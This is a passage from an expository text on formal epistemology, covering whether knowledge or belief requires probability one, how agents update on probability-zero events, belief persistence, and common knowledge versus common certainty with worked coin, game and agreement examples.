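Greco answers the betting objection by arguing that the offer of a bet can make a person take more possibilities seriously. He imagines three boys explaining a board game to Scrooge. They assure him that a die can land only on one of its six faces. Scrooge then offers to pay each of them a nickel if it does, provided they pay him all their savings and half their lifetime earnings if it balances on an edge. Two of the boys now say that it might balance on an edge, although nobody has learned anything new about dice.

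We can apply this to the coin from the first section:

| | Worlds taken seriously | Probability of "heads or tails" | Expected value of the 10-million-dollar bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the offer | h, t | 1 | 1 dollar |
| After the offer | h, t, e | 0.999999 | about −9 dollars |

Unlike in the original model, the agent never treats the edge as a live possibility with probability zero. On this view, in finite cases, she is certain of a claim exactly when she has ruled out its being false. Greco notes that infinite cases are different, because someone may give a claim credence one without believing it outright.

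Roger Clarke had already built a formal framework for the idea in *Belief Is Credence One (In Context)* (2013). It identifies outright belief with credence one and makes a person's credences depend on which alternatives she takes seriously in a given context. A second, global credence function covers all the possibilities and governs how the local credences change with context, so a credence of one can later fall. In *Are Credences Different from Beliefs?* (Clarke and Staffel 2022), he describes credence as a technical generalisation of belief, much as "ellipse" generalises "circle".

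If Greco's time-teller knows that it is 9:55 only while his credence is one, then a stranger can take away his knowledge by offering him an absurd bet, even though neither the screen nor his evidence has changed. Once the stranger leaves, the time-teller may know the time again. Some philosophers accept this consequence, and Greco cites John Hawthorne and Jason Stanley, who argued on other grounds that what a person knows depends partly on what is at stake. Anyone who thinks that knowledge depends only on the facts, a person's evidence and how she uses it will see this consequence as a reason to reject the view.

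Greco also gives reasons, unrelated to betting, to think that belief shifts. A friend tells you that a party starts at eight, and you accept it. Later you remember that it is a surprise party, so you check the invitation. Greco describes this as gaining credence one and then retreating from it. If you never had credence one in the starting time, you must have learned something else from your friend, perhaps only that she *said* "eight". But high enough stakes could make you doubt that as well. A person who never gives anything credence one must therefore keep track of a vast range of possibilities, which outright belief was meant to spare us. This would be hard for any human being, but the difficulty might be a reason to doubt that we have precise credences at all, rather than to think that so many of them equal one.

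Keefe (2026), in *Belief, Certainty and Vagueness*, argues against the context-dependent view. She believes that Strasbourg is in France, but even when nobody is offering her a bet, she does not think it would be good to bet everything she owns on this to win one pound. Clarke can reply that considering the bet already changes the context. But credences have to show up in a person's dispositions somehow, and if too many questions about them change the context, it is hard to say what having credence one amounts to.

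Keefe also points out that she is confident both that London is in England and that Bern is in Switzerland, but more confident about London. In a relaxed context both beliefs would have credence one, so the difference would appear only in the global credences, which then look more like what we ordinarily mean by degrees of confidence. Confidence also depends on more than which possibilities are live. An optimist and a pessimist can take the same possibilities seriously and weigh them differently. An author who works through every objection to a claim takes more possibilities seriously than one who ignores them, and may end up more confident as a result.

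These are good objections to treating local credences as a measure of people's confidence, but they are less damaging to the modest idea that people treat some claims as settled while they reason about others. A modeller does the same when she leaves the possibility of a coin landing on its edge out of her model.

Dodd (2017) argues, without appealing to changes of context, that believing a claim requires credence one in it. A map of Europe that puts Amsterdam north of Paris rules out its being south of Paris. Dodd argues that to believe a claim is likewise to represent it as true, which rules out its being false, whereas any credence below one leaves that possibility open. Keefe replies that this confuses what a representation rules out with how confident someone is in it. A traveller may follow the map while suspecting that it contains mistakes.

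### Evidence as knowledge

Williamson defends the other version of the requirement, which concerns evidential probability rather than credence. He takes a person's evidence to be everything she knows, so any φ she knows is part of what we condition on and has probability one. In a possible-worlds model, we condition on the set of accessible worlds, so the entailment axiom holds automatically.

Carter, Kelp and Simion classify this as a new form of infallibilism. They define fallibilism as the view that you can know a claim even if your evidence does not entail it. For Williamson, your evidence does entail whatever you know, but only because what you know is part of your evidence. He does not accept the sceptic's demand for *independent* evidence that entails the claim, so on his account probability one does not show that a claim is unusually secure. The newspaper reader's evidence gives probability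 one to the result of the match if she knows it, while Lottie's evidence gives only probability 0.9999 to her losing because she does not know that she will lose. This describes the difference between them but cannot explain it, because we have to decide what each of them knows before we can calculate the probabilities.

The betting objection applies here too. If a woman knows a claim, its evidential probability is one, so the 10-million-dollar bet has a positive expected value on her evidence. Yet it still seems unwise to accept. Williamson's unmarked clock suggests an explanation. When the hand is at 30, the woman knows that it is between 20 and 40, so a bet on that band has an expected value of 1 dollar. If the hand were at 31, one of her 21 accessible positions would lie outside the band, and the expected value would be about −476,000 dollars. It would be lower still at positions further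 away. On her evidence, 30 is only one of 21 equally likely positions, so although the bet is favourable on her evidence, the probability is 20/21 that it is very unfavourable on her evidence. This makes her reluctance understandable, but refusing still violates the rule of maximising expected value. Anyone who thinks that refusing is correct must change that rule or the evidential probabilities that go into it.

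Williamson explains differently why an ordinary believer may refuse. He understands outright belief in a claim as a disposition to rely on it as a premise when deciding what to do. This disposition comes in degrees and usually weakens as the stakes rise. There may be few claims, if any, that a person would rely on whatever the stakes. She can therefore believe outright that it is 9:55, by being sufficiently disposed to rely on it, and still refuse to bet her life. Willingness to rely on a claim also need not match credence in it. Lottie, for example, has a very high credence that she will lose but may be entirely unwilling to rely on it.

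Beddor argues that a person's evidence is what is epistemically certain for her, rather than what she knows. Moon reports two of Beddor's reasons: it sounds odd to say that something is certain but the evidence leaves open that it is false, and "99 per cent likely" and "99 per cent certain" seem interchangeable. If Beddor is right and certainty is harder to attain than knowledge, the policeman with the false identity card knows something whose evidential probability is below one. So whether knowledge requires evidential probability one depends largely on what we count as evidence.

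### Knowing with a chance of error

Fallibilists who allow knowledge with a probability below one have the simplest answer to the betting objection. Greco's time-teller knows that it is 9:55, his credence is 0.999999, and he refuses the bet because he would lose 9 dollars on average. This explanation doesn't require him to lose any belief when he is offered the bet.

Fallibilists have to explain why it sounds wrong to say "I know that the shop is shut, but it might be open". One reply in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's survey is that mentioning a possibility suggests that it is relevant to whether the speaker knows, which conflicts with her claim to know. On this view, the sentence is misleading rather than false.

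Deduction is a harder problem for fallibilists. Suppose that a historian knows each of the 1,000 independent claims in her book, and each has a probability of 0.999. The probability that all of them are true is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 0.37. If she knows whatever follows from what she knows, she knows that her book contains no mistakes, even though it probably does. To avoid this, a fallibilist has to deny that she knows the conjunction, and so give up axiom K, which has been part of every logic of knowledge discussed so far. Philosophers call the corresponding puzzle about belief the preface paradox, because authors often admit in a preface that some errors must remain. Keefe concludes from it that rational *belief* need not be closed under deduction. This is much harder to accept for knowledge, since careful deduction from known facts is one of the main ways we extend it.

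Even a short inference can lose probability. Williamson considers someone who reasons from "A or B" and "not A" to "B". If each premise has a probability of 80 per cent, the probability of B can be anywhere from 60 to 80 per cent. If the premises have probability one, so does B. A dissertation that shares its title with Stanley's paper, *Knowledge and Certainty*, defends the view that we know all and only what is certain for us, partly because this explains how we can extend knowledge by deduction and use it as evidence. This explanation is a better reason to accept the entailment axiom than the odd sentences about certainty, because Stanley's rule about assertion does not explain it away.

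Keefe instead proposes a vague threshold below one for belief. "Believes", like "tall", has borderline cases and may depend on more than one scale. A man who slowly forgets a college neighbour's surname over thirty years, and can recall it only now and then, is a borderline believer, though not necessarily because his confidence is falling steadily. With a vague threshold, we don't have to explain why belief should begin at 0.95 rather than 0.949. But it doesn't help with Lottie, because a large enough lottery puts her probability above the whole borderline region.

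Sarah Moss offers a way to keep a strict requirement while limiting its unwelcome consequences. *Full Belief and Loose Speech* starts from the tension between two thoughts, that fully believing something seems incompatible with doubting it and that an attitude requiring credence one seems to be of little interest. Keefe counts Moss among those who identify belief with credence one, but Moss also holds that knowledge can be probabilistic. Lottie can know that she will very probably lose without knowing that she will lose. Greco uses this to explain what we may say. To assert "it will very probably rain", we need to know that it very probably will, but not that it will.

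Moss's kind of knowledge differs from knowing a fact about a probability. In Fagin and Halpern's language, an agent can know that her probability for φ is at least 0.9999, and what she knows is an event, the set of worlds where her probability is that high. *Are Credences Thoughts about Probability?* (2025) notes that for Moss the contents of probabilistic thoughts are not propositions. It also reports a reason not to treat these thoughts as being about one's own probabilities. If Amy is half confident that her package has arrived, her attitude concerns the package, not her own mind. A possible-worlds model that included Moss's kind of knowledge would need a new truth clause, because K applies only to sets of worlds.

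Richard Jeffrey rejected probability one for all empirical claims and reserved it for logical truths. He was happy to replace the traditional notions of belief and knowledge with degrees of belief, so the betting objection is not a problem for him. His position becomes sceptical only if we add the entailment axiom. In a model where every world has positive probability, the axiom makes every world accessible, and the agent knows only what is true in all of them.

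Greco doubts that never being certain makes sense even as an ideal. An agent who never rules anything out, and never has to let a new possibility in, must start with every possible theory already under consideration. But scientists regularly come up with theories that nobody had considered. There may not even be a complete set of theories, since for any range of distinctions there may be a finer one. Greco concedes that this does not prove the ideal incoherent. But it does mean that anyone who recommends that humans approximate the ideal needs to explain what space of possibilities an ideal agent would spread her probabilities over.

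## What happens when something certain turns out to be false?

The agent with the coin is certain that it shows heads or tails. Suppose she now looks and sees it standing on its edge. To conditionalize on what she has learned, B, she would work out her new probability for each claim A as follows:

> pr(A | B) = pr(A ∧ B) / pr(B)

In this case B is "the coin is on its edge", which has probability zero, so the formula divides zero by zero. She has learned something true, but the rule gives her no new probabilities.

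When B has positive probability, conditionalization gives an answer, but it never lowers a probability of 1. If pr(A) = 1, the worlds in B where A is false have total probability zero, so pr(A ∧ B) = pr(B) and pr(A | B) = 1. Likewise, a claim with probability zero stays at zero. Surprising evidence can greatly raise the probability of a hypothesis, but not if that probability is zero, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* notes. Since pr(B | B) = 1, whatever she learns by conditionalization also becomes permanently certain.

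Knowledge changes differently. When an agent learns a true event, the accessible worlds outside it drop out. The actual world was accessible, and it lies inside the event because the event is true, so it stays. Any plain fact about the coin that was true at all the accessible worlds is also true at those that remain. So true information never refutes S5 knowledge of a plain fact. Suppose the coin is on its edge and a truthful friend describes it in stages:

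| What she has learned | Worlds still accessible | Probabilities of h, t, e |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | h, t, e | 1/2, 1/2, 0 |
| "not heads" | t, e | 0, 1, 0 |
| "neither heads nor tails" | e | undefined |

The second row shows that partial information can do harm. A true report made her certain of tails, which is false, when she had been undecided. She does not come to know tails, because e is still accessible.

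The restriction to plain facts matters because learning can change the truth of claims about knowledge. Before she looked, she knew that she did not know the coin was on its edge, but now that she has looked, she knows that it is.

People also conditionalize on falsehoods. Rescorla (2016), in *On the Proper Formulation of Conditionalization*, calls credence one in a falsehood "misplaced certainty" and points out that many statements of the rule exclude it by describing B, the proposition conditionalized on, as a fact the agent has learned. He thinks the rule should cover it, because scientists conditionalize on instrument readings and players in game theory conditionalize on what they take others to have done, and any of these may be wrong. He argues against restricting B to claims about one's own present experience, such as "it looks to me as if I have hands", because people are arguably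 fallible even about those and most sciences do not use them as data.

### Learning without becoming certain

Richard Jeffrey's remedy was to avoid new certainties. Suppose that experience changes an agent's probabilities for some mutually exclusive claims E₁, E₂ and so on, one of which must be true, and affects her other probabilities only through these. Jeffrey's rule is then:

> new pr(A) = old pr(A | E₁) × new pr(E₁) + old pr(A | E₂) × new pr(E₂) + …

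To apply this to the coin, we give the claim that it landed on its edge a probability of one in a million. Let A be the claim that the coin is unusually thick, which has probability 0.5 if the coin is on its edge and 0.01 if it is not. The agent glances at the coin in bad light, and her probability for the edge rises to 0.9. Her probability for A becomes 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.451. When somebody turns on a lamp, she sees that a shadow misled her, and her probability for the edge falls to 0.01. Her probability for A is now 0.5 × 0.01 + 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0149. She can reverse her first update because her probability for the edge was never zero or one.

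Rescorla uses a similar case to show that conditionalization can go wrong even when the agent gains a certainty. Someone looks at a vase in dim light. Beforehand she gives blue and green probability 1/4 each and "some other colour" 1/2. Afterwards she gives blue 1/100 and green 99/100, so she is newly certain that the vase is blue or green. Let A be "the vase is green and a certain fair coin landed heads". Conditionalizing on "blue or green" would give blue and green 1/2 each, which contradicts her new probabilities, and would give A 1/4. Jeffrey's rule gives A 1/2 × 99/100 = 99/200. Rescorla concludes that we should conditionalize on a new certainty only when that certainty is what changes the agent's other probabilities.

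Jeffrey's rule does not help an agent who is already certain. If the edge has probability zero, the term "old pr(A | edge)" is undefined, as before. If some other claim has probability one, it has probability one conditional on each Eᵢ with positive probability, so the weighted sum, its new probability, is also one. The rule therefore helps only agents who were not already certain of anything about the matter, and we saw that this is hard to achieve with infinitely many possibilities.

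### Starting from conditional probabilities

A second remedy keeps the certainty and changes what we take as basic. Halpern (2018), in *Lexicographic probability, conditional probability, and nonstandard probability*, traces it to Karl Popper and Bruno de Finetti in the 1930s. Instead of defining pr(A | B) by division, we start with a function that gives a value directly, even for some events B of probability zero. It has to meet three conditions:

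- pr(B | B) = 1.
- If A and C have no worlds in common, pr(A or C | B) = pr(A | B) + pr(C | B).
- If A lies inside C and C lies inside B, then pr(A | B) = pr(A | C) × pr(C | B).

The third condition, the chain rule, brings back ordinary division whenever pr(C | B) is positive.

In the coin model, pr(e | {e}) = 1 by the first condition, so when the agent sees the coin on its edge, her probability for "heads or tails" drops from one to zero. If she instead learns only that the coin does not show heads, she becomes certain of tails, as under the ordinary rule. By the chain rule, the edge's overall probability of zero must equal pr(e | {t, e}) × 1/2, so pr(e | {t, e}) = 0.

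When two worlds both have probability zero, the agent's original probabilities don't determine how likely they are relative to each other. Let g be a world where the coin has rolled into a gap in the floor, also with probability zero. The chain rule requires only that pr(e | {e, g}) times zero be zero, so any value from 0 to 1 satisfies it. We might choose 3/4, which adds information about the agent.

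### A ranked list of probability functions

Lawrence Blume, Adam Brandenburger and Eddie Dekel proposed a third remedy in 1991, lexicographic probability. The agent has a ranked list of probability functions and uses the first unless something happens to which it gives probability zero. Halpern compares this to having a main hypothesis about how the world works and a series of fallbacks. When the agent learns an event, she deletes every function that gives it probability zero and conditionalizes the others. With the same numbers as before, the coin gives:

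| What she has learned | First function | Second function |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | h 1/2, t 1/2 | e 3/4, g 1/4 |
| "not heads" | t 1 | e 3/4, g 1/4 |
| "neither heads nor tails" | e 3/4, g 1/4 | none left |
| "neither heads nor tails, nor on its edge" | g 1 | none left |

A list like this can represent both certainty and knowledge. She is certain of a claim if the first function gives it probability one. She knows a claim if every function gives it probability one, provided that the accessible worlds are exactly those given positive probability by at least one function, as is the case here.

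When there are finitely many worlds, no two functions on the list share a world with positive probability, and the agent can condition on any non-empty event, lists carry the same information as basic conditional probabilities. Lists with overlapping functions can express more. In an example of Halpern's, applied here to a coin that can only land heads or tails, the first function gives each side probability 1/2 and the second gives heads probability one. If the prizes for heads and tails are equal, the agent prefers to bet on heads, but if the prize for tails is larger by any amount, she prefers tails. Conditional probabilities cannot reproduce these preferences, but infinitesimal probabilities can, by making heads more likely than tails by an infinitesimal. Halpern proves that for finite sets of worlds, lists and infinitesimal probabilities support the same preferences.

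Both remedies handle surprising but true information better than the discovery of an earlier mistake. If the agent conditionalizes on the friend's report that a die landed on an even number, she removes the odd numbers from every function on her list. If she then sees a 3, none of those functions gives it a positive probability. She can recover only by going back to her original probabilities and conditionalizing them on the 3 instead, which amounts to withdrawing the friend's report.

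### The move that was not supposed to happen

Null events are hardest to ignore in games where players move in turn. Suppose Bob draws a card, equally likely to be red or black, and does not show it to Ann. He can stop the game, and each player gets 2 dollars, or he can go on, and Ann must guess the colour. If she is right, she gets 3 dollars, and if she is wrong, Bob does. The other player gets nothing.

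Ann is certain that Bob will stop, whatever his card, but she does not know it, because the rules allow him to go on and worlds where he does are accessible to her. If he goes on, she has to guess the color of his card, and her ordinary probability that it is red, given that he went on, is undefined because it is zero divided by zero.

Bob's best choice now depends on what Ann would believe at that point. Suppose the second function on her list gives "red" probability 0.8. She would then guess red, so if Bob has a black card and can predict her guess, he should go on and collect 3 dollars. In that case, Ann was wrong to be certain that he would stop. If her second function instead gives each colour probability 1/2 and she would guess at random, Bob expects only 1.50 dollars from going on, so he should stop with either card. Her certainty is therefore reasonable only if she has suitable beliefs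 about a situation that she is certain will not arise.

Bonanno and Nehring (2000), in *Intersubjective Consistency of Knowledge and Belief*, say that game theorists are led to study knowledge and belief together by trying to model a player's beliefs after an unexpected move. Battigalli and Siniscalchi (1999) gave each player a probability function for every relevant hypothesis, such as "this point in the game has been reached", and connected these functions by the chain rule. De Vito (2024), in *Complete conditional type structures*, still describes these conditional beliefs, and players' beliefs about one another's, as central to analysing sequential games.

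### Which beliefs should persist?

Battigalli and Bonanno (1997), in *The Logic of Belief Persistence*, look for the logic of an agent who changes her mind no more than new information requires. At each date she has a partition, which represents her knowledge, and a set of worlds she thinks may be actual. We can read this set as the support of her probabilities. The support lies inside her cell of the partition and is the same at every world in the cell, so the two Kraus–Lehmann axioms linking knowledge and belief hold. Their belief operator B becomes Cert on this reading.

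Their condition on the models covers only information that does not contradict her certainties. If the old support shares at least one world with the new cell, the new support must consist of exactly the worlds they share. This is what conditionalization does to the support, leaving the numbers aside. They prove that one axiom, added to S5 for knowledge and KD45 for certainty with the two Kraus–Lehmann links, captures the condition completely:

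> She is certain of φ at date t if and only if she is certain at date t that she will be certain of φ at date t + 1.

The left-to-right direction of the axiom implies that if what the agent knows tomorrow is consistent with what she is certain of today, she keeps all of today's certainties. The right-to-left direction implies that anything she is newly certain of tomorrow follows from what she was certain of today together with something she knows tomorrow.

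In the coin example, let date 0 be before the agent looks and date 1 after, when her cells are {h}, {t} and {e}. If the coin shows heads, her old support {h, t} and her new cell {h} share h, so she becomes certain of heads. If the coin is on its edge, her old support and new cell share nothing, so the condition does not apply. Her new support must still lie inside her cell, so she becomes certain that the coin is on its edge. The axiom holds at date 0 because she is certain of "heads or tails" and also certain that she will still be certain of it at date 1, since she keeps that certainty at both h and t. She loses it only at the edge world. An agent who obeys the axiom can therefore lose a certainty, but she gives probability zero to losing it.

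Kraus and Lehmann had suggested a simpler principle, that someone who believes something keeps believing it until she knows that it is false. Battigalli and Bonanno show why this is too strong. Suppose a woman is certain that her brother is at home and that her sister is too. She learns that at least one of them is out, but not which. She does not know that her brother is out, nor that her sister is, so by the principle she keeps both beliefs, even though she is now certain that they are not both true.

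Battigalli and Bonanno's result also depends on knowledge being true. If an agent's information can be false, she might receive the information "tails" at date 0 and "heads" at date 1. Her old support and her new cell then share no world, so the condition on the models holds automatically. But at date 0 she is certain of tails and certain that she will not be certain of it at date 1, so the axiom fails.

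### Conditioning on being certain

People often explain pr(A | B) as the probability one would give A if one knew B. In an ordinary probability model this is only a gloss, because the model contains no event of knowing or being certain of B. Di Tillio, Halpern and Samet (2014), in *Conditional belief types*, make it part of the mathematics. Each world has its own conditional probability function, so "her probability for A given B is at least 0.7" is itself an event, and she can have probabilities about it. They then study three axioms, each stronger than the one before:

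- *Introspection*: she is certain of her own conditional probabilities.
- *Echo*: if she gives A probability at least p at every world in B, then her probability for A given B is at least p, whichever world is actual.
- *Determination*: whenever her probability for A given B is at least p, she is certain, given B, that her unconditional probability for A is at least p.

Echo implies that she can condition only on events about her own beliefs, and that each such event B is the same event as her being certain of B. Her probability for A given B is then an average of the probabilities she has for A at the worlds in B. Under determination, this average is just her probability for A in a single state of mind.

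Under this restriction, the agent in the original coin model cannot condition on the coin's being on its edge. She has the same probabilities at h, t and e, so no event about her beliefs separates e from the other two worlds. If we add a world where the coin is on its edge and she has seen that it is, she can condition on being in that world. Her conditional probabilities are then the ones she would have after seeing the coin on its edge.

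In games, this describes how players think about their own unchosen actions. In an example from the paper, the first player can end the game with a payoff of 2, and is certain that she will. If she plays on, the second player has two possible replies, and the first player gives each a probability of 1/2. One of her two plans for continuing gives her 5 against the first reply and nothing against the second. By her present beliefs, that plan has an expected payoff of 2.5, so she should play on. But echo lets her judge each plan by the beliefs she would have if she were a player who chose it. For this plan, those beliefs give the first reply a probability of only 0.3, so its expected payoff is 1.5. The other plan's is 1.2. Both are less than 2, so ending the game counts as rational.

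Most game theory assumes that a player's beliefs about her opponents do not depend on which of her own strategies she is considering. In the models of Di Tillio and colleagues this is a separate condition, so we can also study players who violate it. But Di Tillio and colleagues say that echo is unsuitable as a model of learning. Ann was certain that Bob would stop, and she needs to know what to think when he goes on. The models of Battigalli and Siniscalchi are better for this, because in them a player remains certain of what her initial beliefs were, whatever hypothesis she conditions on.

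### Forgetting and misleading evidence

So far, nobody has lost knowledge of a plain fact. Battigalli and Bonanno call this perfect recall, meaning that the worlds accessible at a later date are always among those accessible earlier. The axiom "whatever she knows today she will know tomorrow" captures it. Because their operators are dated, the axiom applies even to claims about knowledge, so tomorrow she will still know that she did not know a given fact today.

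Persistence fails when people forget. Suppose the agent has looked at the coin at date 0 but has forgotten what she saw by date 1, so that her three cells have merged into {h, t, e}. If the coin shows heads, her old support {h} lies inside the new cell, so the persistence condition requires her support to remain {h}. If it shows tails, her support must likewise remain {t}. But she has the same information in both cases, so her support must be the same. Battigalli and Bonanno accept that their condition has no motivation without perfect recall.

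Conditionalization has the same trouble, since it cannot lower her probability for heads once it is one. Williamson, who equates evidence with knowledge, says in *Knowledge-First Inferential Evidence* that evidential probabilities change by conditionalization only while no knowledge is lost. When knowledge is lost, we go back to the prior distribution and condition it on what the person knows now. For the agent who has forgotten, the probability of heads returns to 1/2.

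The paper defends this view of evidence against Jeffrey Dunn, who argued in 2014 that it is inconsistent. Someone wakes, sees light through the curtains and infers that the sun has risen. In Dunn's numbers, seeing the light raises the probability that it has risen from 0.5 to 0.9. But if she can come to know it by inference, it becomes part of her evidence and has probability one. Dunn found the last step mysterious because she has received nothing new from outside. Williamson replies that inference takes time. At first her evidence includes only the light, and it grows once she has drawn the conclusion and knows it. This seems to me a good answer to the charge of inconsistency, but it makes probability one easy to reach by fallible means.

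Suppose she now learns that a film crew has set up floodlights outside her window. The sun has in fact risen, so her new evidence is true but misleading, and most people would say that she no longer knows. But the floodlights had a probability above zero, so ordinary conditionalization keeps the probability that the sun has risen at one. Basic conditional probabilities and ranked lists do the same, since they differ from ordinary conditionalization only when something of probability zero happens. Williamson can say that she has lost the knowledge, and that her probability is now whatever the light and the floodlights together support. Others could say that she never knew. Lamarre and Shoham proposed that knowledge is belief that no further truth would defeat, and the truth about the floodlights would have defeated her belief from the start.

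In Williamson's best-known case, from *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000), you see a red ball and a black ball go into an empty bag. Somebody then draws a ball and puts it back, 10,000 times, and it is red every time. The draws don't prove that no black ball went in, but Williamson thinks you should stop being certain that one did. But if you give probability one to a black ball having gone in, and are sure that it is still there and that the draws are fair, this run of draws has probability 1/2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰. Since that is positive, conditionalization leaves you certain. A strict Bayesian can accept this, on the ground that unlikely things happen and that anyone prepared to change her mind was not really certain.

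Suppose instead that you had allowed one chance in a million that both balls were red. After 20 red draws in a row, the two hypotheses would be about equally probable, and after 30 the probability that there is a black ball would be about 0.0009. Williamson thinks that you know about the black ball at first and then stop knowing. While you know, the evidential probability that there is a black ball is one. On these figures, if you stop knowing after ten draws, that probability drops only to 0.999. If you stop after thirty, it drops from one to 0.0009 in a single draw, although that draw was no more informative than the one before it.

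## What changes when several agents reason about one another?

Suppose that Ruth and Tom are both in the position of the agent with the coin. Neither has looked, and both consider it possible that the coin is on its edge but give that probability zero. Each is certain of "heads or tails", certain that the other is certain of it, and so on without end, because their probabilities are the same at all three worlds. If the coin is on its edge, both are wrong, and neither can discover the mistake by thinking about what the other thinks.

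Halpern and Moses, in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (1990), define a claim as common knowledge in a group if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on for every finite number of repetitions. If we replace "knows" with "is certain of", we get common certainty.

In a model, φ is common knowledge at w exactly when φ is true at every world we can reach from w by a finite chain of accessibility links, whichever agents the links belong to. With countably many worlds, the same test works for common certainty if we instead use links from each world to the worlds in any agent's support there. If agents can know only what is true, every world is accessible from itself, so whatever is common knowledge is true. Common certainty can be false because support links need not lead back to the world where they began. From the edge world, they lead only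 to h and t, and never back to the edge world, so "heads or tails" is common certainty there even though it is false.

Halpern and Moses use a puzzle to show why the levels matter. Some children have mud on their foreheads, and each sees every forehead but her own. Their father says that at least one of them is muddy, then asks repeatedly whether anyone can prove she is muddy. If k children are muddy, they all answer no the first k − 1 times, and then the muddy ones answer yes. Suppose only Alice and Bob are muddy. Everyone can already see some mud, so the father tells nobody a new fact about foreheads. But Alice does not know whether she is muddy, so for all she knows, Bob sees no mud. The father's public statement lets her know that Bob knows someone is muddy, which telling each child privately would not have done.

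Now suppose that the father is mistaken and nobody is muddy, but the children give his statement probability one. The false statement "someone is muddy" is common certainty among them. Each child sees only clean faces, concludes that she must be the muddy one, and says so when first asked.

### A group that lacks introspection

Bonanno and Nehring show that common certainty can break a law that each person's certainty obeys. Their example concerns a woman who knows that she is an illegitimate child. An acquaintance wrongly believes that she is legitimate, and also believes that this is common belief between the two of them. We can add probabilities to their two worlds, i (illegitimate) and l (legitimate):

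| Actual world | Her probability for l | His probability for l | Is "she is legitimate" common certainty? |
|---|---|---|---|
| i | 0 | 1 | no |
| l | 1 | 1 | yes |

She is legitimate in world l but not in world i. She always knows which world is actual, while he considers both possible but gives i probability zero. Each person's certainty obeys KD45, but their common certainty violates axiom 5 at i. At i, it is not common certainty that she is legitimate, because she is certain that she is not. Axiom 5 would then require the pair to be commonly certain that it is not common certainty, so he would have to be certain of this too. But he is certain that the actual world is l, where her legitimacy is common certainty.

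Axiom 4 cannot fail in this way, because extending a chain of links from the starting world gives another chain from that world. A different failure occurs at l, where "She is legitimate" is common certainty but the pair do not commonly know that it is common certainty, because he cannot exclude i. In these models, a single person who is certain of something always knows that she is certain of it.

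Bonanno and Nehring trace both failures to a lack of what they call caution. A person is cautious if, whenever she is certain that something is common certainty, she knows that it is. The acquaintance is not cautious at either world. They prove that three statements are equivalent: it is common knowledge that everyone is cautious, it is common knowledge that common certainty obeys axiom 5, and it is common knowledge that the group knows its own common certainties.

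Caution alone does not turn common certainty into common knowledge. Ruth and Tom are cautious, since what they are commonly certain of is the same at every world, but at the edge world they are commonly certain of something false. Nothing false is common certainty between the acquaintance and the woman, but he is not cautious. By Bonanno and Nehring's theorem, the equivalence of common certainty and common knowledge is itself common knowledge if and only if it is common knowledge both that everyone is cautious and that whatever is common certainty is true.

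Individuals can still be wrong under these conditions. For example, we can add a third world, m, where the woman is legitimate but wrongly certain that she is not. At i and m she is certain of i but cannot rule out m, and at l she knows that she is legitimate. The acquaintance considers all three worlds possible and gives l and m probability 1/2 each. Every world is now reachable from every other, both by knowledge links and by support links, so common certainty and common knowledge coincide. At i, he is still wrongly certain that she is legitimate.

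Suppose the woman pays him 10 dollars at m, and he pays her 1 dollar at i or l. She never gives m positive probability, so at every world she is certain of gaining 1 dollar. He always expects to gain 10/2 − 1/2 = 4.50 dollars. Both facts are common knowledge, and they could multiply the stakes as often as they liked. Bonanno and Nehring call this state disagreement, which they define as the pair being commonly certain that they are *not* commonly certain that nobody is mistaken.

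If there is also no disagreement, and it is common knowledge that everyone is cautious and that common certainties are true, then each individual is certain of exactly what she knows. This is a many-agent version of the collapse of certainty into knowledge that Lenzen found for one agent, and it does not assume that anyone who is certain of something is certain that she knows it.

Bonanno and Nehring reject the premise that common certainties are known to be true. For a group of one, it means that the person is certain only of what she knows. They also doubt that rational people must be commonly certain that nobody is mistaken. For example, a man and a woman might both take it for granted that she is legitimate, until she privately checks her birth certificate and finds that she is not. She is then certain that he is wrong, although neither has reasoned badly. The ban on disagreement seems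 to them the best candidate for a requirement of rationality, because it restricts people's beliefs only where those beliefs are common.

### Why people cannot agree to disagree

Aumann's 1976 theorem concerns people who start with the same probabilities and then learn different things. For example, suppose there are four equally likely worlds, 1 to 4, and the event E is {1, 4}. Ruth learns whether the world is in {1, 2} or {3, 4}. Tom learns only whether it is 4.

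| Actual world | Ruth's cell | Ruth's probability for E | Tom's cell | Tom's probability for E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | {1, 2} | 1/2 | {1, 2, 3} | 1/3 |
| 3 | {3, 4} | 1/2 | {1, 2, 3} | 1/3 |
| 4 | {3, 4} | 1/2 | {4} | 1 |

At world 1, Tom and Ruth know each other's probabilities, and the two probabilities differ. This does not contradict the theorem, because the probabilities are not common knowledge. Tom considers world 3 possible, and if world 3 were actual, Ruth would consider world 4 possible, where Tom's probability is 1. So Tom does not know that Ruth knows his probability.

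To see why common knowledge would force them to agree, let M be the set of worlds reachable from the actual one. M is a union of Ruth's cells and also a union of Tom's. If it is common knowledge that Ruth's probability for E is q, then it is q in each of her cells in M. The probability of E given M is a weighted average of those probabilities, so it is q too. If it is also common knowledge that Tom's probability for E is r, the same argument shows that the probability of E given M is r, so q = r.

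Conversation can bring this about. When Tom announces "one third", everyone can exclude world 4. If the world were 3, Ruth would now know it, and her probability would drop to zero. She announces "one half" instead, so Tom can exclude world 3, and his probability rises to 1/2.

The argument divides by the prior probability of M, so M must not be null. Suppose Ruth and Tom both see the coin on its edge, but cannot see whether it faces the window or the wall. Both had given the coin landing on its edge probability zero, so their shared prior does not determine how likely "window" now is. Ruth may give it 0.9 and Tom 0.2, and both numbers may be common knowledge. To rule this out, we would also have to assume that they share conditional probabilities for null events.

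The proof also seems to assume that the two people know each other's cells. Aumann (1999) addresses this in *Interactive epistemology II* with a model whose worlds are complete lists of sentences about the facts, what each person knows, and how probable each person finds things. Two lists are in the same cell for Ruth if they contain the same sentences of the form "Ruth knows that …". Her cells follow from what the sentences mean, so nobody has to learn them separately.

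### Rebuilding common knowledge from probability one

In *Common Knowledge with Probability 1* (1987), Adam Brandenburger and Eddie Dekel let "knows" mean "gives probability one" and ask whether Aumann's account in terms of information still works. The difficulty is that cells do not record which worlds are null. Suppose that Ruth has not looked at the coin and gives the edge probability zero, while Tom has heard whether the coin is lying flat. His cells are {h, t} and {e}, and hers is {h, t, e}. At h, "heads or tails" is common certainty, since each is certain of it, each is certain that the other is, and so on. It is not common knowledge, because Ruth's information does not rule out the edge.

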